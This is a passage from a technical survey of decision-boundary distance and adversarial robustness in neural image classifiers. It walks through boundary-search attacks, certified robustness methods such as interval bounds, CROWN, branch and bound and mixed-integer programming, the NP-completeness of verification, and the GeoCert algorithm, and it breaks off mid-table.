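Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, search directly for the nearest boundary point. They call any point on the decision boundary a *flip point*. To find the closest flip point between class c and a rival, they minimise the distance from x while requiring that the two classes have equal softmax outputs and that no other class has a higher one. By the result on nearest ties, a search that covers every rival can drop the second requirement. They prefer flip points to adversarial examples partly because a continuous network usually has no nearest adversarial example, since another one is always slightly closer to the boundary.

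This minimisation is difficult because it can have several local solutions. Network A has two. The point (1, −0.3) is at distance 0.8 from the original input, and (0.75, 0.25) is at distance 0.778. Each is closer to the original input than any other boundary point near it. A solver that only accepts shorter distances can't get from the first to the second, because moving between them along the boundary means passing the corner (1, 0), at distance 0.854.

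Running different solvers, or the same solver from different starting points, can reveal that a solver has missed the closest flip point, because a flip point can't be the closest if another run finds one nearer to the input. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used three optimisation packages and their own algorithm. The results almost always agreed, and for fewer than 5 per cent of images some algorithms found closer flip points than others. Agreement makes it more likely that the solvers have found the minimum but doesn't prove it. For ReLU networks, exact methods can prove it by searching the activation regions.

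The test network distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It had 12 hidden layers with smooth activation functions and took 200 numbers summarising each photograph as input. For one image, the closest flip point was 0.178 away. A standard attack, which searches for the input within distance 0.5 that most favours the wrong label, returned an adversarial example at 0.494. The line from the image to that example crossed the boundary much earlier, so bisection alone would have found a closer one. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point. The same attack would have found nothing within 0.5 and would not have shown how far away the boundary was.

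Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also tested the linear estimate g(x)/‖w‖, which other researchers had used as the distance to the boundary without checking any labels. It was too small by a factor of about 2 for images closer than 0.01 to the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away. The estimate assumes that the margin keeps falling at its initial rate, so it is too small when the slope flattens out. It can also be too large, as in network A, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the robustness radius.

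The direction of the gradient was much more reliable than the estimated length. Searching along the gradient found boundary crossings that were, on average, 1.06 times as far from the image as the closest flip point. For 7 per cent of the images, the line along the gradient left the set of valid images before reaching a boundary, so the search has to try another direction.

Bisection also can't start on a line whose ends have the same label, even if the line crosses a decision boundary. In the test set, 11 per cent of the lines between correctly classified ships passed through the region labelled plane.

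### Root-finding along the gradient, with an error estimate

Brau and colleagues also search along the initial gradient, and they examine how far the resulting distance can be from the true one. Their Closest Boundary strategy runs a separate search for each rival class and keeps the shortest distance. Their Fast Outer Boundary strategy takes less computation because it runs only one search, on the margin. Both strategies can use either bisection or Newton's method. Newton's method took 3 or 4 evaluations, compared with about 17 for bisection, but it may skip the first boundary crossing and return a later one.

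Let d be the true L2 distance to the boundary and t the distance found along the gradient. Brau and colleagues prove that, for any ρ between √2 and 2, there is a neighbourhood of the boundary in which

d ≤ t ≤ ρd.

The left side always holds, because t is the distance to a boundary point. The right side depends on two properties that hold close enough to a smooth boundary:

1. The search direction differs from the direction of the nearest boundary point by less than some angle α.
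2. Near that point, the boundary stays inside a flat slab that extends a distance of d cos 2α to either side.

To cross the whole slab, the search has to advance d + d cos 2α towards the boundary. Because it travels at an angle of up to α, its path is at most (d + d cos 2α)/cos α long, which simplifies to 2d cos α. So ρ is 2 cos α.

Dividing the upper bound t by ρ gives a lower bound, so no adversarial example is closer than t/ρ. But this holds only if the input is in the neighbourhood, whose width depends on the smallest gradient and the greatest curvature of the network's output function. Brau and colleagues say that this width can't be calculated explicitly for an arbitrary classifier. The proof also requires a smooth function, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

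The lower bound can be too large, as a small change to network A shows. Let its margin be 1 − ReLU(x₁) − 10 ReLU(x₂). At (0.2, −0.3) the second unit is still off, so the search again finds t = 0.8. With ρ = 1.461, the value that Brau and colleagues recommend, the lower bound would be 0.548. The boundary is only 0.378 away, and the error can't be detected from the calculation.

Brau and colleagues instead estimated the width of the neighbourhood from test images, by finding the smallest distance at which t exceeded ρd. With ρ = 1.461, the estimate was 0.59 for MNIST and 0.13 for CIFAR-10. The lower bound was too high for 0.21 per cent of the MNIST images within that distance of the boundary, and for 0.12 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. These failure rates are probably underestimates, because the "true" distance in the experiment was the shortest found by three attacks, which is only an upper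 bound. The lower bound can help decide which inputs to examine further, but it doesn't prove robustness.

The experiments also compared average distances for images fairly close to the boundary. The penalty method in the table minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for keeping the original label.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest Boundary with bisection | 1.467 | 0.483 |
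| DeepFool | 1.526 | 0.346 |
| Penalty method | 1.198 | 0.289 |
| Shortest found by three attacks | 1.172 | 0.283 |

Searching along the initial gradient overestimated the average distance by 25 per cent on MNIST and 71 per cent on CIFAR-10. DeepFool did better on CIFAR-10, evidently because it corrects the direction after each step. The penalty method came closest but needed more than 30,000 network evaluations per image.

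### Attacks that use only labels

Someone testing a commercial service may see only its final answer, without logits or gradients. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only that answer. It starts from an image of random pixels that has a different label from the original. At each step it moves the image slightly in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original constant, and then slightly towards the original. It keeps the new image only if its label still differs from the original's.

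The attack adjusts its step sizes using the labels. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways steps, about half of those steps should land on points that still have the different label. A much lower share means the steps are too long. The attack has converged when the steps towards the original input shrink to zero.

On MNIST, its median distance was about 28 per cent larger than that of Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack and slightly smaller than DeepFool's. On ResNet-50, a large network for ImageNet photographs, it found smaller distances than Carlini and Wagner's attack did, but not smaller than DeepFool's. No method was best on every network, so running several and keeping the smallest distance makes sense.

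Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the steps that the Boundary Attack would reject. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. Bisect between the current adversarial example and the original input, and keep the end with the different label.
2. From that point, take short steps in many random directions and record the labels. Add up the directions that give a different label and subtract those that give the original one. The sum points roughly at right angles to the boundary, away from the original class.
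3. Step in this direction, halving the step until the label is different from the original. The next round bisects back to the boundary.

In network A, the first round starts at the bisection point (1, −0.033) and moves in the exact direction to (1.843, −0.033). Bisecting back towards (0.2, −0.3) gives (1, −0.170), which reduces the distance from 0.843 to 0.810. The next round reduces it to 0.804, and the distances approach 0.8, at the local minimum (1, −0.3). Chen and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions, the version with exact gradients converges to a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at right angles. Both the nearest boundary point and the local minimum (1, −0.3) have this property.

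Part 2 works only very close to the boundary. If the bisection stops too early, nearly all the random steps get the same label and give little information about direction. In d dimensions, a random step of length δ changes the distance to the boundary by only about δ/√d. Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/d of the distance from the original, so in the L2 norm they bisect until the interval is d^(−3/2) of its initial length. That takes 15 halvings for an MNIST image and 26 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 input numbers. Most of the queries are for the random steps, which start at 100 per round.

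The table gives median L2 distances from Chen and colleagues' experiments, for attacks in which any wrong label counts as success. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet columns are for ResNets.

| Queries | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 2.78 | 36.86 |
| 1,000 | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 0.56 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | Boundary Attack | 5.45 | 2.34 | 31.95 |
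| 5,000 | HopSkipJump | 1.67 | 0.21 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | Boundary Attack | 1.50 | 0.27 | 2.71 |
| 20,000 | HopSkipJump | 1.48 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, the distance HopSkipJump reached after 1,000 queries was more than eleven times the distance it reached after 20,000, and it had still not converged after 25,000. A distance reported without the number of queries is therefore hard to interpret. If the distance is still falling when the attack stops, the attack needs more queries. If it has levelled off, the attack may have reached a local minimum. Chen and colleagues consider this a particular risk when the attack must produce one specific label.

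*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions at an approximate boundary distance instead of locating the boundary precisely in every direction. If the label has changed at that distance in one direction but not in the other, the first is the better candidate. The unchanged label doesn't rule out an earlier crossing, because the label may have changed and changed back.

All these methods rely on the same input always getting the same label. If a classifier's labels are partly random, one unlucky label can make bisection discard the half that contains the crossing. Repeating a query reveals the randomness, and *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to such classifiers.

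### Measurements of boundary distance and volume

Two studies from 2026 use these methods to measure the boundary around many images. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined how many directions from an image lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50. They compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with one that had adversarial examples added to its training data (adversarial training).

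The table shows their accuracy figures, in percent, after changes of a given L2 length in the nearest direction and in the tenth.

| Length | Normal, nearest | Normal, tenth | Adversarial training, nearest | Adversarial training, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25 | 95.25 | 90.83 | 90.83 |
| 0.1 | 51.43 | 83.82 | 86.29 | 90.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.91 | 10.48 | 79.93 | 90.83 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
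| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36.33 | 73.57 |

For the normally trained network, a change of length 0.5 was enough to change the label in all ten directions for every image. Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther away but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by about four points.

Paiton and colleagues then used bisection along 100 random combinations of the directions they had found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions. For one image, the average distance over combinations of all 50 directions was only 0.093. This result contradicts an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are isolated points. It is consistent with the long distances in random directions that Brendel and colleagues noted, because these combinations use only directions in which the boundary is already close.

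The averages exclude boundary points with pixel values outside the permitted range. In some cases, this left only about 40 per cent of the sampled directions for the normally trained network. Larger changes are more likely to go outside the range, so the averages probably understate the typical distance. Each distance is also an upper bound, because the search for each direction can stop at a local minimum.

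The study also measured how sharply the boundary curves, using versions of the networks with smooth activation functions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near the images and between them. Linearised steps such as DeepFool's should therefore be more accurate on adversarially trained networks.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured the size of the decision boundary in a region. They used bisection between training images of different classes to find 10,000 points near the boundary, halving the interval ten times to place each point within about 0.001 of the boundary in the L-infinity norm. They then drew 100,000 random points from small boxes around these points and counted how many were within a small distance ε of the boundary. A thin layer extending ε on each side of a surface has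 a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area, so the share of random points in the layer indicates how large the boundary is. They made the same measurement in boxes around the training images.

They repeated this for networks trained with different rates of dropout, which randomly disables units during training to improve accuracy on new images. In convolutional networks, the boundary volume around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. In one set of MNIST networks, for example, the volume was smallest at a rate of 0.3 and accuracy was highest at about 0.4. The volume between classes generally rose with the dropout rate. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. These volumes describe a region as a whole, so a small value doesn't rule out a boundary point very close to a particular image.

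To decide whether a point was within ε of the boundary, Burfitt and colleagues took a single gradient step and checked whether the label changed. A step that misses a nearby boundary makes the estimated volume too small. In networks trained well beyond their best test performance, many gradients far from the boundary were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the single step became much less effective. Counting the zero gradients reveals this failure, and Burfitt and colleagues recommend a different attack in such regions.

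## Proving that no boundary enters the ball

Attacks give only upper limits on the robustness radius. A guarantee needs a lower limit, as Singla and Feizi (2019) point out in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*. The usual way to get one is to calculate a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If this bound is positive, the ball contains no boundary point, so every input in it has label c. If the bound is zero or negative, it doesn't settle whether the ball contains a boundary point, because the true minimum margin may be higher.

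If a ball contains no boundary point, the minimum of the margin over the ball is positive, because a continuous function attains its minimum on a closed ball. An accurate enough lower bound would therefore prove every such ball robust. Methods differ in how close their bounds come to the true minimum and in how long they take.

### The Lipschitz test

The reasoning behind Leino and colleagues' rule for abstaining also gives a certified radius. If K is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, the margin at distance r from x is at least g(x) − Kr. This is positive as long as

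r < g(x)/K,

so x is robust at every radius below g(x)/K.

In network A, the margin is steepest in the upper right quadrant, where its gradient is (−1, −1) and its L2 slope is √2. At (0.2, −0.3) the margin is 0.8, so the test certifies a radius of 0.8/√2 = 0.566. The true L2 radius is 0.778. The certified radius is smaller because the test uses the steepest slope over the whole distance, although the second unit is off within 0.3 of the input, so the slope there is at most 1. Using a slope of 1 for the first 0.3 and √2 after that raises the certified radius to 0.3 + 0.5/√2 = 0.654.

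Finding the smallest valid K for a large network is difficult. A common substitute is the product of the weight matrices' norms, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This product is a valid K because a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. For a network with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi multiply the norm of the first weight matrix by the length of the difference between two classes' output weights. The result is exactly √2 for network A. For the margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) it is 2, twice the true slope, because the calculation doesn't account for the two units never being on together. In deep networks, such overestimates multiply from layer to layer.

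Estimating K from the slopes at sampled points doesn't give a certificate, since the margin may be steeper between the samples. Singla and Feizi's simplex certificate avoids K. It takes the smaller of two distances, one from the input to the nearest tie of the linear function that holds in its activation region, and the other from the input to the edge of that region. It is very fast to compute, but at (0.2, −0.3) in network A the tie is 0.8 away and the edge is 0.2 away, so it certifies a radius of only 0.2.

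### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of each input number in the ball and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lowest value combines the lower ends of the inputs that have positive weights with the upper ends of those that have negative weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write this as

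lower end = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper end = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where l and u are the lower and upper ends of the inputs, b is the added constant, and W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end with zero.

In network A, this calculation gives the exact minimum of the margin over any L-infinity ball, because each unit depends on a different input. It certifies every radius below the true value of 0.55, whereas the Lipschitz test stops at 0.4 in this norm. When several units share an input, intervals do worse. Take a network with one input s and the margin

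h(s) = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) + 0.5,

and let the ball run from −1 to 1. The first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so the lower bound is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The true minimum is 0.5. The bound pairs the first unit's value at s = −1 with the second unit's value at s = 1, and no single input produces both. Wang, Pei and colleagues, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, call this the dependency problem. (The Lipschitz test with multiplied norms fails here too: it uses K = 2 and certifies only 1.5/2 = 0.75 around s = 0.)

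Splitting the ball at s = 0 solves the problem.

| Range of s | ReLU(s + 1) | ReLU(s) | Lower bound on h | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both halves have a positive lower bound, so neither contains a boundary point. Wang, Pei and colleagues prove that repeated halving brings the bounds arbitrarily close to the true range in a finite number of steps. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which they tested their verifier, ReluVal. But for a 784-pixel digit image, halving the range of every pixel just once would produce 2^784 boxes.

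ReluVal also reduces the need for splitting by keeping formulas instead of plain ranges. In one of its examples, x lies between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. Two units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. Plain intervals put the output between 0 and 22. But both units are always on, so the difference simplifies to x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16.

### Linear bounds

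Formulas of this kind run into trouble at an *unstable* unit, one whose input t can be either positive or negative in the ball. CROWN, a widely used method, encloses such a unit between two straight lines. If t ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. CROWN works backwards from the margin, replacing each unstable ReLU with its lower line where the ReLU raises the margin and with its upper line where it lowers it. This produces a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over a ball is its value at the center minus the radius times the size of its gradient (the sum of the absolute entries for an L-infinity ball, the length for an L2 ball).

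For h on the ball from −1 to 1, the first unit is always on and contributes s + 1. The second is unstable, and its upper line is (s + 1)/2. So

h(s) ≥ (s + 1) − (s + 1)/2 + 0.5 = s/2 + 1,

which is lowest at s = −1, where it equals 0.5. Linear bounds find the true minimum here without any splitting.

They aren't always exact. If the ball runs from −2 to 2, both units are unstable and the lower bound becomes (α − 0.5)(s + 1). Its minimum is −0.5 with α = 1 and −1.5 with α = 0. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives a minimum of zero, but a proof needs a positive one. The true minimum is still 0.5. α-CROWN is the version of CROWN that adjusts these slopes, one for each unstable unit, by gradient ascent.

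### Branch and bound

Instead of cutting the ball at arbitrary places, a verifier can split on the state of a ReLU. Repeating this makes the method complete:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the ball is robust.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and consider two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
3. Calculate a bound for each case. Drop the cases with positive bounds and split the others again.
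4. Return "robust" when no case is left, or "not robust" when an input with a negative margin turns up.

On the ball from −2 to 2, splitting on ReLU(s) is enough. When that unit is on, s is at least 0, so h is (s + 1) − s + 0.5 = 1.5. When it is off, h is ReLU(s + 1) + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. If a case needs further splitting, the process ends at the latest when every unit has a fixed state, because the network is then linear and linear programming can find the exact minimum. Splitting k unstable units can produce up to 2^k cases, so the method is practical only if good bounds eliminate most of them early.

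In a deep network, fixing a unit's state usually doesn't cut the ball into smaller boxes, and CROWN cannot use the extra condition. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the condition into the bound. If the case requires a unit's input t to be at least zero, then subtracting βt from the margin, with β ≥ 0, never raises it. Any lower bound on the result is therefore a lower bound on the margin in that case. Suppose the linear lower bound on the margin is p − q + 0.5, p and q each range from −1 to 1, and the case requires p − q ≥ 0. The ranges alone give a lower bound of −1.5. With β = 1, subtracting p − q leaves 0.5, which proves that the margin is positive in this case.

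The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this method with adjustable slopes. Linear programming can handle the same conditions, but graphics processors can evaluate many β-CROWN bounds in parallel. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can split the input into smaller boxes and process tens of thousands of them at once.

### Verdict boundaries in the search tree

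The cases form a tree in which each branch fixes one more unit. Along a path from the root, the bound usually rises until it becomes positive. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, call the places where this happens the verdict boundary. This boundary separates proved from unproved cases in the tree and is unrelated to the decision boundary in the input space.

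Ordinary branch and bound calculates a bound at every step along a path. BMiner, a tool by Ren and colleagues, skips steps by fixing several units at once. One version tries 1, 2, 4 and 8 further splits, and so on, until the bound is positive, and then bisects. Another extrapolates from the bounds it has already calculated. If the bound is −0.8 at the root and −0.6 after two splits, it should reach zero after about eight, so the tool tries eight and corrects the guess if necessary. Skipping loses no cases, because after proving the case with units 1 to 8 in chosen states, the tool still has to examine the case where unit 1 has the opposite state, the case where unit 1 is as chosen but unit 2 is not, and so on down the path.

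The experiments covered 500 verification problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, on two fully connected MNIST networks and three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. The extrapolating version took on average 17 to 29 per cent less time than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. The largest saving was 44.7 per cent, and in the worst case the extrapolating version was 16.7 per cent slower because it overshot and had to go back. The doubling version saved only about 4 per cent. Within the time limit, the extrapolating version proved 373 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 364, so the gain is mostly in speed.

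The method assumes that further splits don't lower the bound, but they can, because α,β-CROWN readjusts its slopes after each split and may make them worse. A drop in the bound can waste time but can't produce a false proof. On more than 97 per cent of the paths in α,β-CROWN's search trees for four of the networks, the bound never fell. For the larger MNIST network the figure was 72 per cent, but the average saving was still 17.9 per cent.

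### Mixed-integer programming and SMT solvers

Mixed-integer programming leaves the case search to a general-purpose optimiser, which accepts linear inequalities and variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a ReLU with input t between l and u, output y, and a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

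y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ ua, y ≤ t − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = t. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The optimiser can search a fixed ball for a negative margin, or minimise the distance to an input with a different label, which gives the robustness radius directly. Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the encoding into a linear relaxation with the same upper line as CROWN's.

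Stable units need no variable a, so good ranges for the units make the problem much smaller. For h on the ball from −1 to 1, only the second unit needs the variable. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval bounds and use slower linear programming only for units that still look unstable. On a digit classifier with an L-infinity radius of 0.1, their method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image and examined about 2 cases when the ranges were calculated for the ball. With ranges calculated for all valid images, the averages rose to 58 seconds and about 650 cases. On one MNIST classifier, their method settled every test image at this radius, finding an adversarial example for 4.38 per cent and proving the rest robust.

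SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical reasoning about on/off choices with a procedure for linear inequalities. Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier, temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, fixes these errors one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only if the fixes keep failing. Its successor, Marabou 2.0, adds up the errors and tries to reduce the total to zero, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe. NeuralSAT records impossible combinations of unit states to avoid exploring them again. In the example, s can't be positive while s + 1 is negative, so once the solver has recorded this, it can skip every case with the second unit on and the first off.

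### How hard the problem is

All these complete methods can be slow because the problem they solve is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved. The problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in a given box that meets given linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. A "yes" is easy to check, since a list of which units are on reduces the problem to linear inequalities. The proof of hardness is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a formula so that every clause, such as "p or not q or r", is true.

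A single hidden layer is enough to turn a 3-SAT formula into a question about local robustness. Use one input for each variable, and take the L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. Every input then ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Build the margin from these terms:

- For each clause, add a term such as ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
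- For each variable, add ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is the distance from p to the nearer of 0 and 1.
- Subtract 0.5.

If some choice makes every clause true, the margin there is −0.5. If none does, the margin is at least 0.5 throughout the ball, because rounding every input to 0 or 1 leaves some clause false, and that clause's term is then 1. If the rounding changes the inputs by d in total, undoing it lowers that term by at most d, while the variable terms add exactly d, so the sum is at least 1 before subtracting 0.5. The margin at the center is positive, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

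This network has one hidden unit per clause and two per variable. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of competition problems whose networks have the same number of units. The problems are built from formulas with up to 100 variables, 50 that have solutions and 50 that don't. Because the answers are known in advance, the problems can expose errors in verifiers.

Finding an adversarial example is thus NP-complete in the L-infinity norm, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete, the corresponding class for "no" answers. Unless P equals NP, no method can settle every such question in time polynomial in the network's size. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. It also doesn't prove that the worst case takes exponential time, although Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that it does for complete verifiers.

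### Bracketing the robustness radius

A verifier checks one radius at a time, but repeated queries can narrow down the robustness radius. Each "robust" verdict raises the lower limit, and each adversarial example lowers the upper limit. For network A in the L-infinity norm, the Lipschitz test gives a lower limit of 0.4, and DeepFool's adversarial example gives an upper limit of 0.816. Querying the midpoint of the remaining interval each time gives 0.608 (not robust), 0.504 (robust), 0.556 (not robust) and 0.530 (robust). The radius is therefore between 0.530 and 0.556, and its true value is 0.55.

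Unlike bisection along a line, this search can't converge to the wrong crossing. Each ball contains all the smaller balls around the same input, so as the radius grows, the correct verdict changes from robust to not robust only once. However, if the verifier returns "unknown" for some radii, further halving may not close the gap between the largest radius proven robust and the smallest shown not to be.

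In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues run several queries at once to reduce the waiting time. They cancel the query at the smaller radius if the one at the larger radius returns "robust", and cancel the query at the larger radius if the one at the smaller radius finds an adversarial example. Running two queries at a time cut the average time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but raised the total processor time from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds.

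They used this search to study how the radius varies between images. For each of 12 normally trained MNIST networks, they took the first 100 training and first 100 test images and kept those the network classified correctly, which gave 2,301 cases in all. They searched a grid of L-infinity radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour per query. In all but 61 cases, they located the radius to within one step.

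The distributions show why comparing networks at a single radius can be misleading. At radius 0.012, one network was robust for 100 per cent of the training images and another for 93 per cent. At radius 0.04, the first was robust for 49 per cent and the second for 66 per cent. The radii for training and test images didn't differ significantly.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test didn't reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could allow predictions about new images without verifying them all. With at most 100 images per sample, the test could easily miss moderate departures from a log-normal distribution. A fitted distribution also doesn't certify any particular image. For most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks, the same test rejected a log-normal distribution.

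Adversarial training also made the radii much harder to determine. For one MNIST architecture, it multiplied the number of timeouts by about 60 to 70. For a convolutional MNIST network trained with large perturbations, every test image had at least one undecided query between the largest proved radius and the smallest refuted one, and the average gap was 0.036. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, 62 per cent of the test images had no successful query. Distributions of the proved radii alone could therefore understate the robustness of such networks.

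### Choosing a method

Starting with an attack makes sense because a single adversarial example shows that a boundary enters the ball. Ren and colleagues tested a tool designed to find counterexamples quickly. It found 44 in 500 problems, while α,β-CROWN found 7. But the tool proved 80 fewer properties than α,β-CROWN, so it doesn't replace a verifier.

The Lipschitz test suits a system that must certify each new input as it arrives, because once K is known it needs only one run of the network. It is useful only if training has kept K small. Interval bounds also take little computation, and one of their main uses is in certified training, which favours networks with a positive lower bound around their training examples. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that tighter linear bounds consistently give worse results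 in training than intervals. One explanation is that the tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and harder to optimise. The best current methods combine intervals with adversarial examples. Certified training often lowers accuracy on unchanged images but produces networks that are easier to verify.

For an already trained network, linear bounds are a good first method to try, followed by branch and bound if they are inconclusive. Branch and bound can split the input, which works best with few inputs, or split ReLUs, which works better for images. Mixed-integer programming is a reasonable choice for small networks, especially for finding the exact radius, and α,β-CROWN uses it on smaller networks. SMT solvers are convenient when the question includes logical conditions beyond a simple ball.

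Current verifiers can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. The CIFAR-100 networks in the 2026 competition have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but some of its queries allow changes to only one pixel. Ladner and colleagues also report how α,β-CROWN performed on six convolutional networks with certified training, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the results for four of them.

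| Data and L-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At radius 2/255, the verifier proves fewer images robust for the wide CIFAR-10 network than for the standard one, but it times out on more than twice as many. The wide network's true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust could be as high as 74.61 per cent, so the table doesn't show which network is more robust.

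Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 26.8 gigabytes on a single graphics processor to calculate linear bounds for a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units. Dividing the calculation between two processors halved the memory on each, but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. With the second method, they completed a robustness proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

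The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the number of unstable units in the ball also matters. One set of competition problems, Relusplitter, rewrites networks to have more unstable units while computing the same function. This makes the proof harder to find without changing the correct verdict.

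## Computing the exact distance to the boundary of a ReLU network

A verifier that checks one radius at a time narrows the robustness radius to an interval, and each query usually starts from scratch. GeoCert, an algorithm Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds the exact radius for a ReLU network in a single search. It starts in the activation region that contains the input and works outwards through neighbouring regions until it reaches the decision boundary.

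Within one linear region of the network, the boundary is flat, so its nearest point is easy to find. Alexandr and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the whole problem to the number of regions that matter and the way their pieces of boundary fit together.

### Regions that meet face to face

An activation region is a polytope, a shape described by linear inequalities. Its flat sides are called *facets*. A *polyhedral complex* is a collection of polytopes in which any two that touch share a complete face, such as a whole side or a corner. Square tiles in a grid form a polyhedral complex, but bricks in an ordinary wall don't, because the long side of each brick rests on parts of two others.

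Jordan and colleagues prove, by adding one unit at a time, that the regions of a ReLU network form a polyhedral complex. The straight crease of a first-layer unit cuts each region it crosses into two parts that share the cut as a facet. A later unit's crease can bend between two regions, but the unit's input is continuous, so the cuts in both regions meet their shared facet at the same points. The decision boundary cuts the regions in the same way, so the set of inputs with label c is also a polyhedral complex.

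In a polyhedral complex, every facet either belongs to two polytopes or lies entirely on the outer boundary. The boundary therefore has no more pieces than there are inequalities describing the polytopes. Other unions of polytopes can have far more boundary pieces than inequalities. Jordan and colleagues construct an example from one thick slab and several thin slabs that cross it. Ten thin slabs can divide each side of the thick one into 56 pieces in three dimensions and 1,024 pieces in 784 dimensions, although 22 inequalities describe all eleven slabs. The result for complexes doesn't limit the number of regions.

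Crossing a facet between two regions normally switches exactly one unit, so the search can find a neighbour by changing one unit's state. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) proves that almost all ReLU networks have creases in the general position that this kind of argument needs. One exception is the earlier network with margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where both units switch at x = 0 and changing the state of only one gives a "region" that consists of a single point.

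### The queue of facets

GeoCert keeps a list of facets sorted by their distance from the input, called a priority queue.

1. Find the region that contains the input, and put its facets in the queue.
2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue.
3. If this facet is on the decision boundary, return its distance and stop.
4. Otherwise, open the region on the other side, unless the search has already opened it. Add its facets to the queue and return to step 2.

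In network A, the input (0.2, −0.3) lies in the region where only the first unit is on. The table shows the search in the L2 norm.

| Facet removed | Distance | Region opened | Facets added, with distances |
|---|---|---|---|
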